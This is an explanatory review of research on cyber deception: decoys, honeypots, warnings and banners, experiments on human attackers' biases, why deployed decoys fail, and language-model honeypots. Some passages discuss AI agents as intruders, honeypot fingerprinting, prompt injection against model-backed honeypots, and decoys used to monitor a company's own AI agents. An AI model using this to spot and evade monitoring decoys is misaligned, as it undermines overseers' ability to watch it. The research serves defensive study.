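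The statistics should also be read with some caution. The researchers tested many measures and left out non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so readers can't tell how many tests found nothing. For the stolen account, the paper reports a p-value of 0.0034, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.034. The difference in reported exploits between participants with and without decoys was significant in the 2021 paper (p = 0.011) but not in the dissertation's earlier analysis (p = 0.076).

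A company that only wants to detect intruders would gain little from a warning like this. Everyone set off alerts anyway, and the warning made the first alert come about nine minutes earlier.

### A warning with no decoys

Some participants who received a warning but faced no decoys still blamed deception for their difficulties. One reported that the network was "filled with deception" and described spending most of the day on false trails. Another said "successful deception" was why they had not obtained a single exploit. These participants had either lost time to their own suspicions or found an excuse for an unsuccessful day.

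It is less clear that the warning had this effect on the whole group. Warned participants reported fewer successful exploits than those with neither decoys nor a warning (4.8 versus 8.4), and fewer of them took valuable files. But they launched nearly the same number of EternalBlue attacks on real machines, and Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on the group's performance.

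The best sign that attackers lost time comes from pooling everyone who received the warning, with or without decoys. They took an average of 175 minutes to target their first real machine in Metasploit, compared with 129 minutes for everyone else, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The evidence on confidence is similarly tentative. Among people who were warned but had no decoys, those who believed more strongly in the deception tended to be less confident, though Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues describe the correlation as marginal. When decoys were present, people who correctly suspected deception tended to be more confident.

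One reason for the weak result may be that the warning did not make people very suspicious. It was only a sentence in the instructions, and it aroused less suspicion than the decoys, which were machines that behaved strangely. At the end of the test day, participants said whether they thought they had faced deception, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The average was 3.6 with decoys and 2.2 without, a clear difference. It was 3.2 with the warning and 2.6 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

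Ferguson-Walter attributes this to the simulated network being too tidy. Real networks are full of abandoned machines, odd settings and users who ignore the rules, and a suspicious attacker can mistake any of these for a trap. In the pilot, which ran on a live network, the false warning did lead the team to hunt for decoys. The explanation is plausible, but that team had also received a more specific warning and had already encountered real decoys. Ferguson-Walter concedes in the dissertation that the Tularosa results don't make a strong case for warnings without decoys.

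A warning might also discourage attackers. *Lessons Learned from SunDEW* (2020) describes a hacking competition and a user study that tested decoys inside a web application, including on attackers who knew about the deception. *Honeyquest* cites it as evidence that warnings deter attackers. In Tularosa, however, warned attackers set off more alerts than unwarned ones. These findings may be compatible, since the settings and decoys differ, but a defender can't assume that a warning will lead attackers to set off fewer alerts.

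### False answers from a single computer

The Tularosa decoys were separate machines, whereas *The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) tested deception inside the computer the attacker was using. The study's software, Moonraker, intercepted certain commands and returned false results.

The participants were 59 employees of a technology company, who believed that they were evaluating a training course in red teaming. After a 90-minute video, they had two and a half hours to steal a list of the programs running on a machine that controlled industrial equipment. For 29 of them, Moonraker interfered at nearly every step:

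- A command that listed the machines on the network also showed two that did not exist.
- Connecting to one of these appeared to succeed, but the next step failed.
- On real machines, the first attempt to copy a program across delivered a different program under the same name.
- A scheduled task ran five minutes later than requested.
- The stolen list arrived corrupted, which people noticed only if they opened it.

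In the comparison group, 63% of participants completed the task, and significantly fewer of the deceived participants did. The deceived participants who succeeded took 106 minutes on average, excluding the built-in five-minute delay, compared with 76 minutes in the comparison group. The fastest deceived participant needed 64 minutes, compared with 20 for the fastest person in the comparison group. Another seven deceived participants sent a file without completing the steps needed to make it correct, and they may have believed that they had succeeded.

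Shade and colleagues also report that participants spent 3.5 times as long on the nonexistent machines as on the real ones. This partly reflects the design, because the nonexistent machines came first and last in the list, and 97% of all participants started at one end. In the comparison group, 67% of commands succeeded, compared with 55% in the deceived group. The researchers call this difference significant, but their reported test statistic is too small to support that.

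When asked directly, only 41% of the deceived participants thought the system had tried to deceive them. One said afterward, "I couldn't tell if it was me or the network." The deceived group reported more confusion and surprise, but no more frustration or self-doubt. On the first day of Tularosa, participants who faced decoys were likewise more confused, but there was no significant difference in frustration. Decoys do not seem to reliably upset attackers, although defenders often hope they will.

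The experiment supports the claim that deception impedes attackers, using a different technique and different people, but it is a less realistic test than Tularosa. Almost three-quarters of the participants had no red teaming experience, and more than a third of the comparison group failed without any deception. The researchers also blocked or forbade several common commands because Moonraker couldn't falsify their results. A skilled attacker who could choose any tools might have got around the deception without noticing it.

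### Measuring temptation with a questionnaire

Honeyquest, by Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, gave participants a questionnaire instead of having them carry out an attack. Two of the four authors work at Dynatrace, which sells monitoring and security software.

Honeyquest shows people short pieces of text that an attacker might see while exploring a system, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. Participants mark the lines they would attack and the lines they think are traps, in the order they would act. They can also mark nothing. A decoy is enticing if many people mark it for attack and few mark it as a trap.

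The 47 participants (35 security professionals and 12 hacking-competition players) gave 3,669 answers, typically in about 19 seconds each. Of the 174 texts, 71 had decoys, 23 had real weaknesses and 80 had neither. When a text had a decoy, participants marked the decoy for attack in 37% of answers and recognized it as a trap in 15%. They marked real weaknesses for attack in 44% of answers about texts that had them.

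The 37% figure is hard to interpret because participants marked lines for attack so readily. They marked at least one line in 44% of answers to the harmless texts. Some explained that they thought it better to mark too much than too little, but on a real network every unnecessary step risks detection.

This readiness to mark things affects all of the figures, so comparisons between decoys are more informative than any single figure. They are still rough, because participants answered only 76 of the 174 texts on average and some decoys received fewer than 30 answers. A file named "private-key.pem" tempted people in 66% of answers. A file named "passwords.txt" tempted them in 46%, but people recognized it as a trap in 49%. Participants almost never noticed some of the subtler decoys, such as a fake address for recording log messages. The best decoys were noticeable without being obvious traps.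 Ordinary files can also be models for new decoys. People often wanted to open the file that stores a user's past commands, and nobody suspected it.

The questionnaire also tested whether decoys distract people from real weaknesses. Participants saw the same text with a weakness at two separate points, once with a decoy added and once without. Across 216 such pairs, they marked the weakness 87 times (40%) without the decoy and 68 times (31%) with it, which is the 22% relative reduction that Kahlhofer and colleagues report.

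| Decoy added to the text | Weakness marked without decoy | Weakness marked with decoy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake server address in a web reply | 25 | 17 | −32% |
| Fake developer token in a web reply | 26 | 19 | −27% |
| Fake proxy address in a web reply | 27 | 23 | −15% |
| Web request that seems to expose files | 7 | 6 | −14% |
| Fake session code in a web request | 2 | 3 | +50% |
| All five | 87 | 68 | −22% |

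The combined result is statistically significant, but only the first two decoys were significant alone. Both were extra lines in web replies where the real weakness was an outdated version of Apache or PHP, two common web programs. The last two rows have too few marks to support a conclusion. People also contributed several pairs each, so the 216 pairs are weaker evidence than 216 independent pairs would be.

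It is also unclear why the decoys had this effect. Among answers with several marks that included the decoy, participants marked the decoy first in only 36%, though they should have marked it first if it had drawn their attention away from everything else. They may have read from top to bottom, or felt that one or two marks per text were enough. A real attacker who tries a fake token and fails can go back and try the outdated software, so a missed mark might mean only a short delay.

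Honeyquest's rankings of decoys match some earlier evidence from real behavior. Another group had placed files with tempting names on public file-sharing sites and recorded attempts to download them. Three of these names also appeared in the questionnaire, in the same order of popularity, though three items will fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The percentages were very different, with the three names drawing 22%, 9% and 5% of download attempts but 51%, 43% and 17% of answers. The questionnaire looks useful for choosing between designs, but its percentages don't predict how many intruders a decoy will catch.

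Everyone who took the questionnaire knew it contained traps, so they had all, in effect, been warned. The results fit Tularosa's finding that decoys can still work on people who expect them, but can't show how the same people would have answered without that knowledge.

### Professional attackers with nothing to lose

The Tularosa participants had worked in cybersecurity for eight years on average, which made them more realistic stand-ins for attackers than students or Moonraker's computer specialists. But they were all hired through American companies, and they scored higher than the general population on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust. Ferguson-Walter thinks it seems certain that unauthorized hackers and hackers from other cultures differ from them, for instance in how trusting they are, but notes that researchers have no specific data on this. If those attackers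 are less trusting, they might recognize decoys more often or waste more time on false suspicions.

The short sessions probably affected the results more. Over half of the participants said that their usual assignments last a week or more, and over 70% normally work in teams. Losing a few hours can ruin a one-day exercise but matters little in a campaign that lasts months, so the study can't show whether decoys prevent theft or only delay it. A longer exercise would also give attackers time to compare notes, study the machines that never respond to an exploit, and work out what those machines have in common. But these decoys were very basic, and more convincing ones might have fooled attackers for longer.

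Participants also had no reason to fear being caught, because setting off thousands of alerts had no consequences. An intruder who might lose access or face arrest would probably scan less and touch fewer decoys, as the pilot team did once it had read the manual. That would lower the detection rate but slow the attack.

A real attacker who suspects a trap can leave and choose another victim. The Tularosa participants were under contract to keep attacking for the whole day, and Moonraker's volunteers had come for what they thought was a class. Neither experiment could therefore show whether a warning would make some real attackers give up at the outset.

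## Which effects depend on human psychology?

The Tularosa and Moonraker experiments showed that deception can slow attackers down, but not why. Some possible causes come from the attacker's situation. An intruder has no map of the network, must explore to find anything of value, and cannot check whether every machine and password is real. Other possible causes are psychological. People have limited attention, get tired and frustrated, stick with a plan because they have already spent hours on it, hold on to their first beliefs, and fear punishment.

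An AI agent that breaks into a network is in much the same situation as a human intruder, but it may not share human psychological weaknesses. Effects that come from the intruder's situation should therefore carry over to AI agents more reliably than those that come from human psychology.

To tell the causes apart, it helps to imagine an attacker who reasons perfectly and never tires, but has the same information and tools as a human. This attacker would still touch many decoys. Suppose it finds a password that has a probability *p* of being real. A real password is worth *V*, trying any password costs *c*, and trying a fake one brings a further loss *L*, for instance because defenders notice. Trying the password is worthwhile if

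*p* × *V* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

If *V* is 100, *c* is 1 and *L* is 0, the attacker should try any password with more than a 1% chance of being real. If *L* is 50, the threshold rises to 34%. In most experiments participants lose nothing by triggering an alert, so even a perfect reasoner would try passwords it strongly suspected were decoys. Touching a suspicious decoy there is not evidence of a psychological weakness.

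### Disguising honeypots and real machines

Decoys can work without relying on human psychology if attackers have no practical way to tell them from real machines. Defenders can make honeypots look real and also make real machines look like honeypots. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021) tested this "two-sided deception" at Carnegie Mellon University with 48 participants who had passed a short security quiz but were not professional red teamers. They attacked a simulated network of 20 honeypots and 20 real machines, earning points for breaking into real machines and losing points for breaking into honeypots.

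One group faced honeypots with typical giveaways, such as an outdated operating system and very few running programs. A second group faced honeypots disguised as real machines. A third faced the disguised honeypots and real machines that had the giveaways of honeypots. The second and third groups each aimed a larger share of their attacks at honeypots than the first group did. The third group's share was not significantly higher than the second's (p = 0.25), and the groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.89).

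The increase may have little to do with deception, because the disguises also changed how often attacks succeeded. Attacks on honeypots always succeeded without a disguise and succeeded 40% of the time with one. Attacks on real machines succeeded 40% of the time without a disguise and 80% of the time with one. The table shows what would happen if participants chose machines at random and attacked each one until they got in.

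| Group | Attempts per honeypot | Attempts per real machine | Share of attempts aimed at honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguises | 1 | 2.5 | 29% |
| Disguised honeypots | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Disguised honeypots and real machines | 2.5 | 1.25 | 67% |

The shares rise in the same order as in the experiment, even though these imaginary participants ignore what the machines look like. Random choice would also explain why the share of successful attacks that hit honeypots did not differ significantly between the groups. This experiment is weak evidence for two-sided deception, though the idea may still be sound.

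### Signs of bias among red teamers

Participants in Tularosa reported their findings to a fictitious teammate by chat. Ferguson-Walter searched these messages and the end-of-day reports for signs of cognitive bias, or systematic errors of judgment. These signs were most common when decoys were present and announced, and least common when there were neither decoys nor a warning.

The Tularosa researchers later scored more than 4,000 of the chat messages by stricter rules. They counted a case of confirmation bias when someone kept believing a machine was valuable despite contrary evidence, such as a failed exploit. They found 72 cases among 28 people, and a few people accounted for more than half of the cases. Participants clearly changed their minds about a machine in only four cases, and in three of those they had mistaken a real machine for a decoy.

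Some of this persistence was probably reasonable. Most of the 72 cases involved real machines, so the belief that they were worth attacking may often have been correct. A failed exploit is also weak evidence that a machine isn't worth attacking, because even the group with neither decoys nor a warning saw almost five EternalBlue failure messages for every success.

The researchers also reported a framing effect, which normally means that people choose differently when they see the same facts presented differently. Only warned participants described machines as uncertain when first reporting them, 7 times without decoys and 33 times with decoys present. But the warning gave participants new information that would make even a perfect reasoner less certain, so the result doesn't require a bias.

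The evidence on sunk cost is similarly ambiguous. The sunk cost fallacy is continuing with something because of the effort already spent, when the prospects no longer justify it. Johnson, Van Tassel and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Cognitive Engineering (ACE) and Defensive Cybersecurity*, asked participants to catch a fictitious cyber thief. They varied how uncertain the task was and how close it was to completion, and most participants wasted resources regardless of the condition. In *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions* (2025), players kept attempting challenges after repeated failures, even as their chances of success fell. But these players knew that each challenge had a solution, which is a good reason to keep going. A clearer test would compare attackers who have the same prospects but have spent different amounts of effort.

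### Attempts to exploit biases

These studies mostly looked for biases in behavior that would have occurred anyway. ReSCIND, a program run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, instead funds experiments that try to trigger biases in attackers. The program's published results are mixed.

The longest of these experiments gave participants two days to steal data from a simulated business network of 38 machines. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, compared 20 people on an ordinary version of the network with 41 people, in two rounds, on a version containing "triggers", each designed to exploit a particular bias. People who faced triggers made less progress, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495), and most participants overall got no further than the early part of the network. In the later trigger round,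 participants aimed 49.5% of their commands at machines on the route to the target, compared with 67.8% in the ordinary network, a large difference of nearly one standard deviation.

It is less clear that biases caused this behavior. One trigger was a note that contained a possible password and mentioned a slower method of attack. Of the 17 people who found the note, 12 interacted with it. The researchers attribute its appeal to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, because the slower method would feel like a loss of time. But trying a password takes seconds, so a fully rational attacker would usually try it first.

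Another trigger was a set of accounts with names ending in "-adm" that appeared to have administrator rights but did not. It was meant to exploit base rate neglect, the tendency to judge by striking details and ignore how common something is. Beltz and colleagues concede that targeting such accounts is rational, because real administrator accounts often have similar names. They also found no significant change in how participants used administrator accounts.

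The ordinary network had no triggers and nothing in their place. An equal number of false leads with no psychological design might have diverted people just as well. The groups also took part months apart, so they may have differed in other ways.

Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating one bias in *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*. They had 33 experts each attack a network in two one-hour sessions. One server ran recent software with a known flaw, and the other ran software so old that its presence on an up-to-date Windows machine should have made an attacker suspicious. The server with the old software was there in both sessions, but in one of them the researchers added about 20 files that resembled the target.

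With these files present, the median number of interactions with the old server rose from 40 to 104 (*r* = 0.27, where 0.1 usually counts as a small effect and 0.3 as medium). Participants also copied more irrelevant files (*r* = 0.26). The largest effect was on the number of decoy files they took (*r* = 0.45), but the other session had no decoy files. Theft of the real target files did not fall significantly (*r* = 0.07).

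This looks more like a test of attractive files than of base rate neglect, because the out-of-place server was the same in both sessions. A perfect reasoner who found promising files would also spend longer searching for more. Bhat and colleagues also gave participants a standard questionnaire on base rate neglect. If the bias caused the effect, people more prone to it should have changed their behavior more, but the scores did not predict the change. This is only weak evidence against a psychological cause, since the questionnaire had four items, most participants did well on it, and the sample was small.

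ReSCIND researchers also tested whether repetition misleads attackers. *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (Hitaj, Denker and colleagues, 2025) describes hacking contests at a conference in Bangkok, with 16 participants, and an event in Turin, with nearly 60. Some participants saw logs that mentioned a harmless web page far more often than the vulnerable one. The logs had no significant effect on which page people tried first. In one of the two challenges, people in Bangkok who saw these logs spent an average of 31 seconds on harmless pages, compared with 9.5 seconds for the others (p = 0.016). In Turin, the logs instead reduced the time people spent on the vulnerable page.

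The researchers call their own results "slightly contradictory". The p-value from Bangkok also fits a test that counts about 50 page visits separately better than a test on 16 people, and visits by the same person are not independent evidence.

Another experiment tested loss aversion, one of the program's main targets. *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) found that the threat of losing rewards had no significant influence on participants, possibly because they enjoyed the challenge too much to care. GrammaTech, which led a ReSCIND team, acknowledges in *The Cyberpsychology of Hackers* that general psychological principles may not always apply to computer attacks.

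*Deceptive Misuse of Low-Code Platforms* (Pappa and Sane, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which more knowledgeable participants were less susceptible to induced biases and more willing to take risks. If this holds generally, defenses that depend on bias will be weakest against the most capable human attackers.

More evidence should follow. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists studies with larger samples, such as 111 experts who made decisions in simulated attack stories and more than 1,200 people from 30 countries who answered questionnaires. Several other studies are in progress.

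### Emotion and fatigue

In Tularosa, decoys caused the most confusion among participants who had also received the warning. These participants also reported more surprise than those with neither decoys nor a warning. Confusion may be an emotion or an accurate judgment that the network makes no sense. A perfect reasoner might be just as unsure which machines were real.

Physical measurements could help separate stress from uncertainty. The Tularosa researchers recorded participants' heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Ferguson-Walter left comparing these recordings with the events of the attack for later work, so the recordings do not yet support the idea that decoys work by causing stress.

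The evidence on fatigue is even weaker. Beltz and colleagues show the timeline of one participant who interacted with more triggers toward the end of the two days. They suggest that time pressure, frustration and fatigue might build up and make people more prone to bias. They present this as a hypothesis and note that the participant may just have reached the triggers late.

### Warning banners and fear of punishment

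Experiments on fear of punishment need real intruders. A group at the University of Maryland ran several, using honeypots that anyone on the internet could break into. A randomly chosen subset showed a warning banner once the intruder was inside.

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two such trials. The first used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768. The banner significantly shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. For repeated intrusions, the effect on duration was weaker on computers with fast internet connections.

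The banner did not prevent first intrusions, which is unsurprising because nobody could see it before breaking in. It also did not reduce repeat intrusions, even though some of the intruders could have known about it by then.

The group then tested whether a surveillance banner affects what intruders do (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, 2015). According to *Surveillance banners reduce severity, not number, of hacking incidents*, a summary by START, the research consortium that ran the trial, the 660 computers averaged about 4.5 intrusions each, with or without a banner. Among intruders who stayed for more than 50 seconds, those who saw the banner were 8% less likely to type any commands.

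That comparison is weaker if banners make some intruders leave early, as the 2014 trials suggest. The intruders who remain after 50 seconds may then differ between the two groups, even though the computers were assigned at random. START describes the findings as "modest support" for deterrence.

However, another randomized trial, *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017), found that the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders looked through folders or on whether they changed who could access files. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's review of crime-prevention research, rates such banners "Ineffective".

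These trials measured different outcomes, so the 2017 result doesn't directly contradict the finding that banners shorten intrusions. But an effect that appears in one measure and not in a closely related one is not a firm basis for a defense. Automated attacks may have made any effect look smaller, because simple attack programs don't read banners.

Even the shorter visits may not have resulted from fear. Intruders who see a banner also learn that someone may be watching, which raises *L*, the expected loss from staying. A perfect reasoner that wanted to keep its tools and methods secret would also leave sooner.

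### What an AI agent would need

An AI agent can behave as people do without having human feelings. Language models learn from human writing and may reproduce human errors, or they may make similar errors for other reasons. A defender needs to know whether the agent has the property that produces the effect.

| Cause in people | What an AI agent would need for the same effect |
|---|---|
| No map of the network | No prior knowledge of the network, and a task that requires searching it |
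| Inability to check everything | Checks that are unreliable, use up time or money, or risk discovery |
| Limited attention | A tendency to miss important details among many others |
| Fatigue and frustration | Worse decisions as a task gets longer or failures accumulate |
| Sunk cost | More persistence after more effort, even when the prospects are the same |
| Confirmation bias | A tendency to keep an early conclusion despite contrary evidence |
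| Fear of punishment | A goal that detection would obstruct, or a learned tendency to avoid detection |

The situational causes affect some agents more than others. A company might give its own agent a full list of its machines, so the agent would have much less need to explore. An outside agent usually has no such list, but it may be able to check machines much faster than a person can. A disguise that delays a human attacker by an hour might delay the agent by a minute, even though both start with the same information.

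An agent's response to a warning could also depend on things other than fear. A model trained to refuse illegal tasks might stop when it reads in a banner that access is unauthorized, even if it expects no punishment. Another model might ignore the same banner because its operator has told it that the attack is an authorized test.

Some psychological explanations are easier to test in AI agents than in people. To test for a sunk cost effect in people, researchers have to make participants spend real effort, which also tires them and teaches them about the task. With an AI agent, researchers can write the record of past effort themselves. They could give one copy of a model a record of three failed attempts on a server and another copy a record of thirty, then tell both that the server's password has just changed, which makes the old failures irrelevant. If the copy with the longer record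 kept trying longer, past effort would be a likely explanation.

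## Why do deployed decoys fail?

In most of the experiments, researchers had just installed the decoys and were watching them closely. A company's decoys may run for years while the network changes and the people who set them up leave. To detect an intruder, a decoy must lie on the intruder's route, look real enough that the intruder interacts with it, still work, and raise an alert that somebody reads in time. If each condition holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the decoy detects 41% of intruders (0.8⁴). Making it perfectly realistic raises this only to 51%, because each of the other three conditions still fails 20% of the time.

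### Decoys that no intruder meets

In Ben Salem's experiment, nobody touched nine of the forty decoy documents, even though the volunteers were searching for something to steal. Comparable figures for real networks are rare.

*Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to place decoys well. The researchers ran two honeypots that imitated servers for medical images, each containing 50 fake patient records. They could not put them on a hospital's network, so they put one on their university's network and the other with a cloud provider in Frankfurt. Over 324 days, 131 internet addresses sent a basic message to check that a server was responding, but only three went on to request patient records. One of the three, which belonged to an academic institution that says it conducts only harmless scans, made 12 of the 15 requests.

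Yaben and colleagues suspect that many visitors recognized the honeypots and left. Some visitors may never have wanted the records. The researchers' own survey of real medical servers also stopped after the basic message, for ethical reasons. Placement may have mattered, since an attacker interested in hospitals had little reason to look at either address. The study cannot separate these explanations because it had no honeypot inside a hospital for comparison.

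### Decoys that attackers can recognize

Fingerprinting means recognizing a decoy by features that real systems don't share. Several groups have scanned the internet to see how many honeypots can be fingerprinted. *Bitter Harvest* (Vetterl and Clayton) searched for nine widely used honeypot programs. *Detect Me If You... Oh Wait* (Morishita, Hoizumi and colleagues, 2019) looked for honeypots whose operators had left the default settings mostly unchanged. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis, 2021) later combined several methods to make another count.

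| Survey | What the researchers looked for | Number identified |
|---|---|---|
| Vetterl and Clayton | Nine honeypot programs | 7,605 |
| Morishita and colleagues | 14 honeypot programs on default settings | 19,208 |
| Srinivasa and colleagues | Nine honeypot programs | 21,855 |
| Yaben and colleagues | Decoys and other false readings among 6,646 apparent medical-image servers | 2,625 (39%) |

These surveys show that thousands of honeypots were easy for an outsider to identify. They don't show what share of all honeypots attackers can recognize, because nobody knows how many the surveys missed. The counts also don't show growth over time, because the researchers looked for different programs in different ways.

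Large numbers of decoys do not help much if attackers can filter them out. In *There Are Too Many Damn Honeypots*, the security firm VulnCheck counted more than 235,000 honeypots posing as servers for Confluence, a program companies use to share documents, and at most 4,000 real servers. An attacker who chose at random would hit a honeypot 98% of the time, but one who could tell the two apart as VulnCheck did would avoid nearly all the honeypots.

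It is less certain how many attackers try to detect honeypots. OffSeq's *More Honeypot Fingerprinting Scans* reports that some attackers scan for them, and Morishita and colleagues found a list of honeypots on a public website. But Vetterl and Clayton's group had not seen attackers use its fingerprinting techniques against its own honeypots.

Some operators are unconcerned about attackers detecting their honeypots. Morishita and colleagues contacted 11 operators and heard back from four. One of them, the technology chief of a well-known security organization's monitoring center, replied that detection "is not a big issue." That is reasonable if the purpose is to count automated attacks, most of which are crude. But as Morishita and colleagues point out, heavy traffic to a honeypot does not show which attackers stayed away, and these may be the most skilled.

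The surveys covered only honeypots on the public internet, so they do not show that decoys inside a company's network are as easy to recognize. Internal decoys are harder for attackers to study in advance, and the Tularosa decoys fooled nearly all of the professionals despite being basic.

### Decoys that go stale

Developers regularly update honeypot software to remove features that give it away, so a honeypot becomes easier to recognize if its operator doesn't install the updates. Vetterl and Clayton estimated the age of the software on 2,779 honeypots that imitated SSH, the standard service for logging in to a remote machine. In January 2018, 27% had not been updated in 31 months, and only 39% included improvements from seven months earlier. About 20% could still be identified with a fingerprinting technique that had been public for 44 months.

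*Counting Outdated Honeypots*, by Vetterl, Clayton and Walden, reports the results of four scans over ten months. The share of SSH honeypots running Kippo, an abandoned program, fell from 63% to 27%. The number running its successor, Cowrie, rose from 1,212 to 2,021, but the increase does not show whether existing operators upgraded or new ones joined. The researchers had expected most operators to be security professionals, so the poor upkeep surprised them.

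Real systems are often neglected as well. Yaben and colleagues found outdated software on 1,782 of 3,979 real medical-image servers, so a decoy that imitates an old server could blend in. But the decoy's own software still has to be current. They used Dicompot, a honeypot program that no longer has active maintainers, and Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, labeled both of their honeypots as decoys.

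Decoys inside a company can also become outdated when the network around them changes. If the company renames its servers or replaces its login system, decoys that follow the old pattern will stand out. After the British trials, the NCSC warned that keeping decoys in line with a changing network "requires ongoing effort" (quoted in ITPro).

### Decoys that open a new way in

The NCSC also warned that badly configured decoys can give attackers an opening. The clearest documented cases harmed third parties. Morishita and colleagues found that attackers appeared to be using 21 honeypots, which posed as file servers, to distribute malware. The researchers collected 54 malicious files from these honeypots, including cryptocurrency-mining programs and one piece of ransomware.

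A more recent case involves the honeypot Cowrie, which imitates the commands intruders often use to download files from the web. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34469* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that versions before 2.9.0 sent real requests to any address the visitor chose, with no limit on how many. An attacker could therefore flood someone else's website with traffic that seemed to come from the honeypot's owner. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, lists this one as exploited by attackers.

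The flaw was present in the default configuration, so operators were exposed even if they made no mistakes. Removing it required an update, which the surveys suggest many would have been slow to install. Neither case shows an intruder using a decoy to reach its owner's other machines, which is probably what a company would fear most.

### Alerts that come to nothing

A decoy that works as designed can still fail if its alerts are lost among irrelevant ones. The medical honeypots recorded 23,405 sessions, or about 72 a day. When Yaben and colleagues removed connections that were not genuine attempts to use a medical-image server, the total fell by 83% at the university and 57% in the cloud. The 23,405 sessions contained only 15 requests for patient records, about one for every 1,560 sessions.

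Regular bursts of decoy activity at the university came from its own network scanner, an exception to the premise that legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy. A company can configure its decoys to ignore its scanner, but an intruder who takes over the scanner can touch every decoy without raising an alert.

The NCSC warned that without a clear strategy, organizations risk deploying tools that "generate noise rather than insight." A company needs to decide in advance what each alert would mean and who should respond. Grafana Labs had engineers available to act on its Saturday alert, but a company with no weekend staff might not have read the same alert until Monday.

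Companies rarely publicize alerts they ignored, so most evidence of this failure is indirect. Seven of the 11 operators Morishita and colleagues contacted never replied, and malware remained on the 21 abused honeypots long enough for the researchers to find it. This suggests nobody was watching closely, although some messages may have reached the wrong person.

The NCSC is also concerned that badly configured decoys can create a false sense of security. A broken decoy raises no alerts, and neither does a working decoy on a network with no intruders. A company can tell them apart by regularly accessing its own decoys and timing the response. This tests whether the alerts work, but not whether an intruder would find the decoys or believe they were real.

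### Confused buyers and secret decoys

The British trials also revealed problems that begin before anyone installs a decoy. Suppliers use terms inconsistently, so organizations struggle to understand what they are being offered. A buyer who asks for a honeypot might get a simple fake login page or a complete computer that needs constant supervision. According to Infosecurity Magazine, organizations also lacked impartial advice, real case studies and reassurance that the tools were effective and safe. The NCSC plans to standardize its vocabulary and provide more guidance.

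Most organizations in the trials preferred to keep their decoys secret. The agency thinks they may be missing a benefit, because some research suggests that attackers who expect deception become less confident. The Tularosa results support announcing decoys mainly for organizations that actually have them, since a warning alone had no clear effect on attackers' performance in that study. An organization can announce that it uses decoys without saying what or where they are.

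### What language models can repair

Many honeypots are recognizable because they contain the same files and give the same prepared replies. Language models can write new files and replies for each decoy. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to do this, mostly with honeypots that imitate a computer's command line.

In the typical design, a filter first checks each command the attacker types. It answers simple or repeated commands with stored replies, which is faster and cheaper than using a model. It sends other commands to the model, along with the relevant session history and a record of any changes the attacker has made to the simulated computer. The model writes what a real computer would display. A cheaper option is to have a model fill an ordinary decoy with believable files before anyone visits.

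The results so far are modest. In one experiment, five computer science graduate students judged more than 1,400 replies from GPT-3.5 and found 52% convincing. If each reply independently had a 52% chance of convincing an attacker, only 2% of attackers who examined six replies would find them all convincing. GPT-3.5 was already old when the review appeared, and newer models can almost certainly do better.

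Another group put honeypots on the internet for three weeks. Excluding simple scans, attackers sent an average of 5.83 commands to the honeypot running the best language model and 2.96 to the one running Cowrie. This is a clear improvement, but simple scanning scripts accounted for 99.2% of all activity. A longer session also does not prove that the attacker was fooled, since a more capable decoy may let an automated script run further before it fails.

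More convincing text cannot fix every weakness in a decoy. A model can produce text showing that a download succeeded, but it cannot perform the download, and its response times may not match those of a real machine. Realism also conflicts with safety. Cowrie became dangerous because it sent real requests. A model that only simulates requests cannot flood anyone's website, but it is easier to expose.

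Models also introduce new weaknesses. An attacker can flood the model with commands to run up the owner's bill, or use prompt injection, hiding instructions in the input to make the model abandon its role. The filter is partly there to prevent both.

Bridges and colleagues conclude that these honeypots are too expensive to use on simple scripts and not convincing enough to fool skilled people. They consider AI agents the most suitable target, but this is conjecture. Their review also describes Beekeeper, a system that uses a language model to find unrealistic features in honeypots. Attackers could do the same to avoid decoys.

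Language models may also reduce noise. LogPrécis, a small language model trained on honeypot records, labels the apparent purpose of attackers' commands with more than 90% accuracy. A tool like this could help staff find the serious attacks, but someone still has to respond to them.

### Failures that any intruder would expose

Some of these failures depend on who the intruder is, while others are organizational and would occur with a human or an AI agent.

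| Failure | What language models might repair | Does it depend on the intruder? |
|---|---|---|
| No intruder meets the decoy | Little evidence, since evaluations focus on realism, engagement and cost | Partly, because intruders have different goals and routes |
| The decoy is recognizable | Repetitive files and replies | Yes, because intruders differ in skill and in how much they check |
| The decoy is out of date | Old content, if someone arranges for regular replacement | No, although skilled intruders are more likely to notice |
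| The decoy opens a new way in | Some risks from real network traffic, at the cost of new ones | No, although someone has to exploit the opening |
| The alert is lost or late | Some of the work of sorting alerts | Mostly no, although a faster intruder leaves less time to respond |

A company that plants decoys to monitor its own AI agents would have some advantages, because it could use its knowledge of the agents' tasks to choose locations and could test the decoys repeatedly. But it would still need someone to update the decoys when its systems change, exclude legitimate automated activity, and respond to alerts at any hour.

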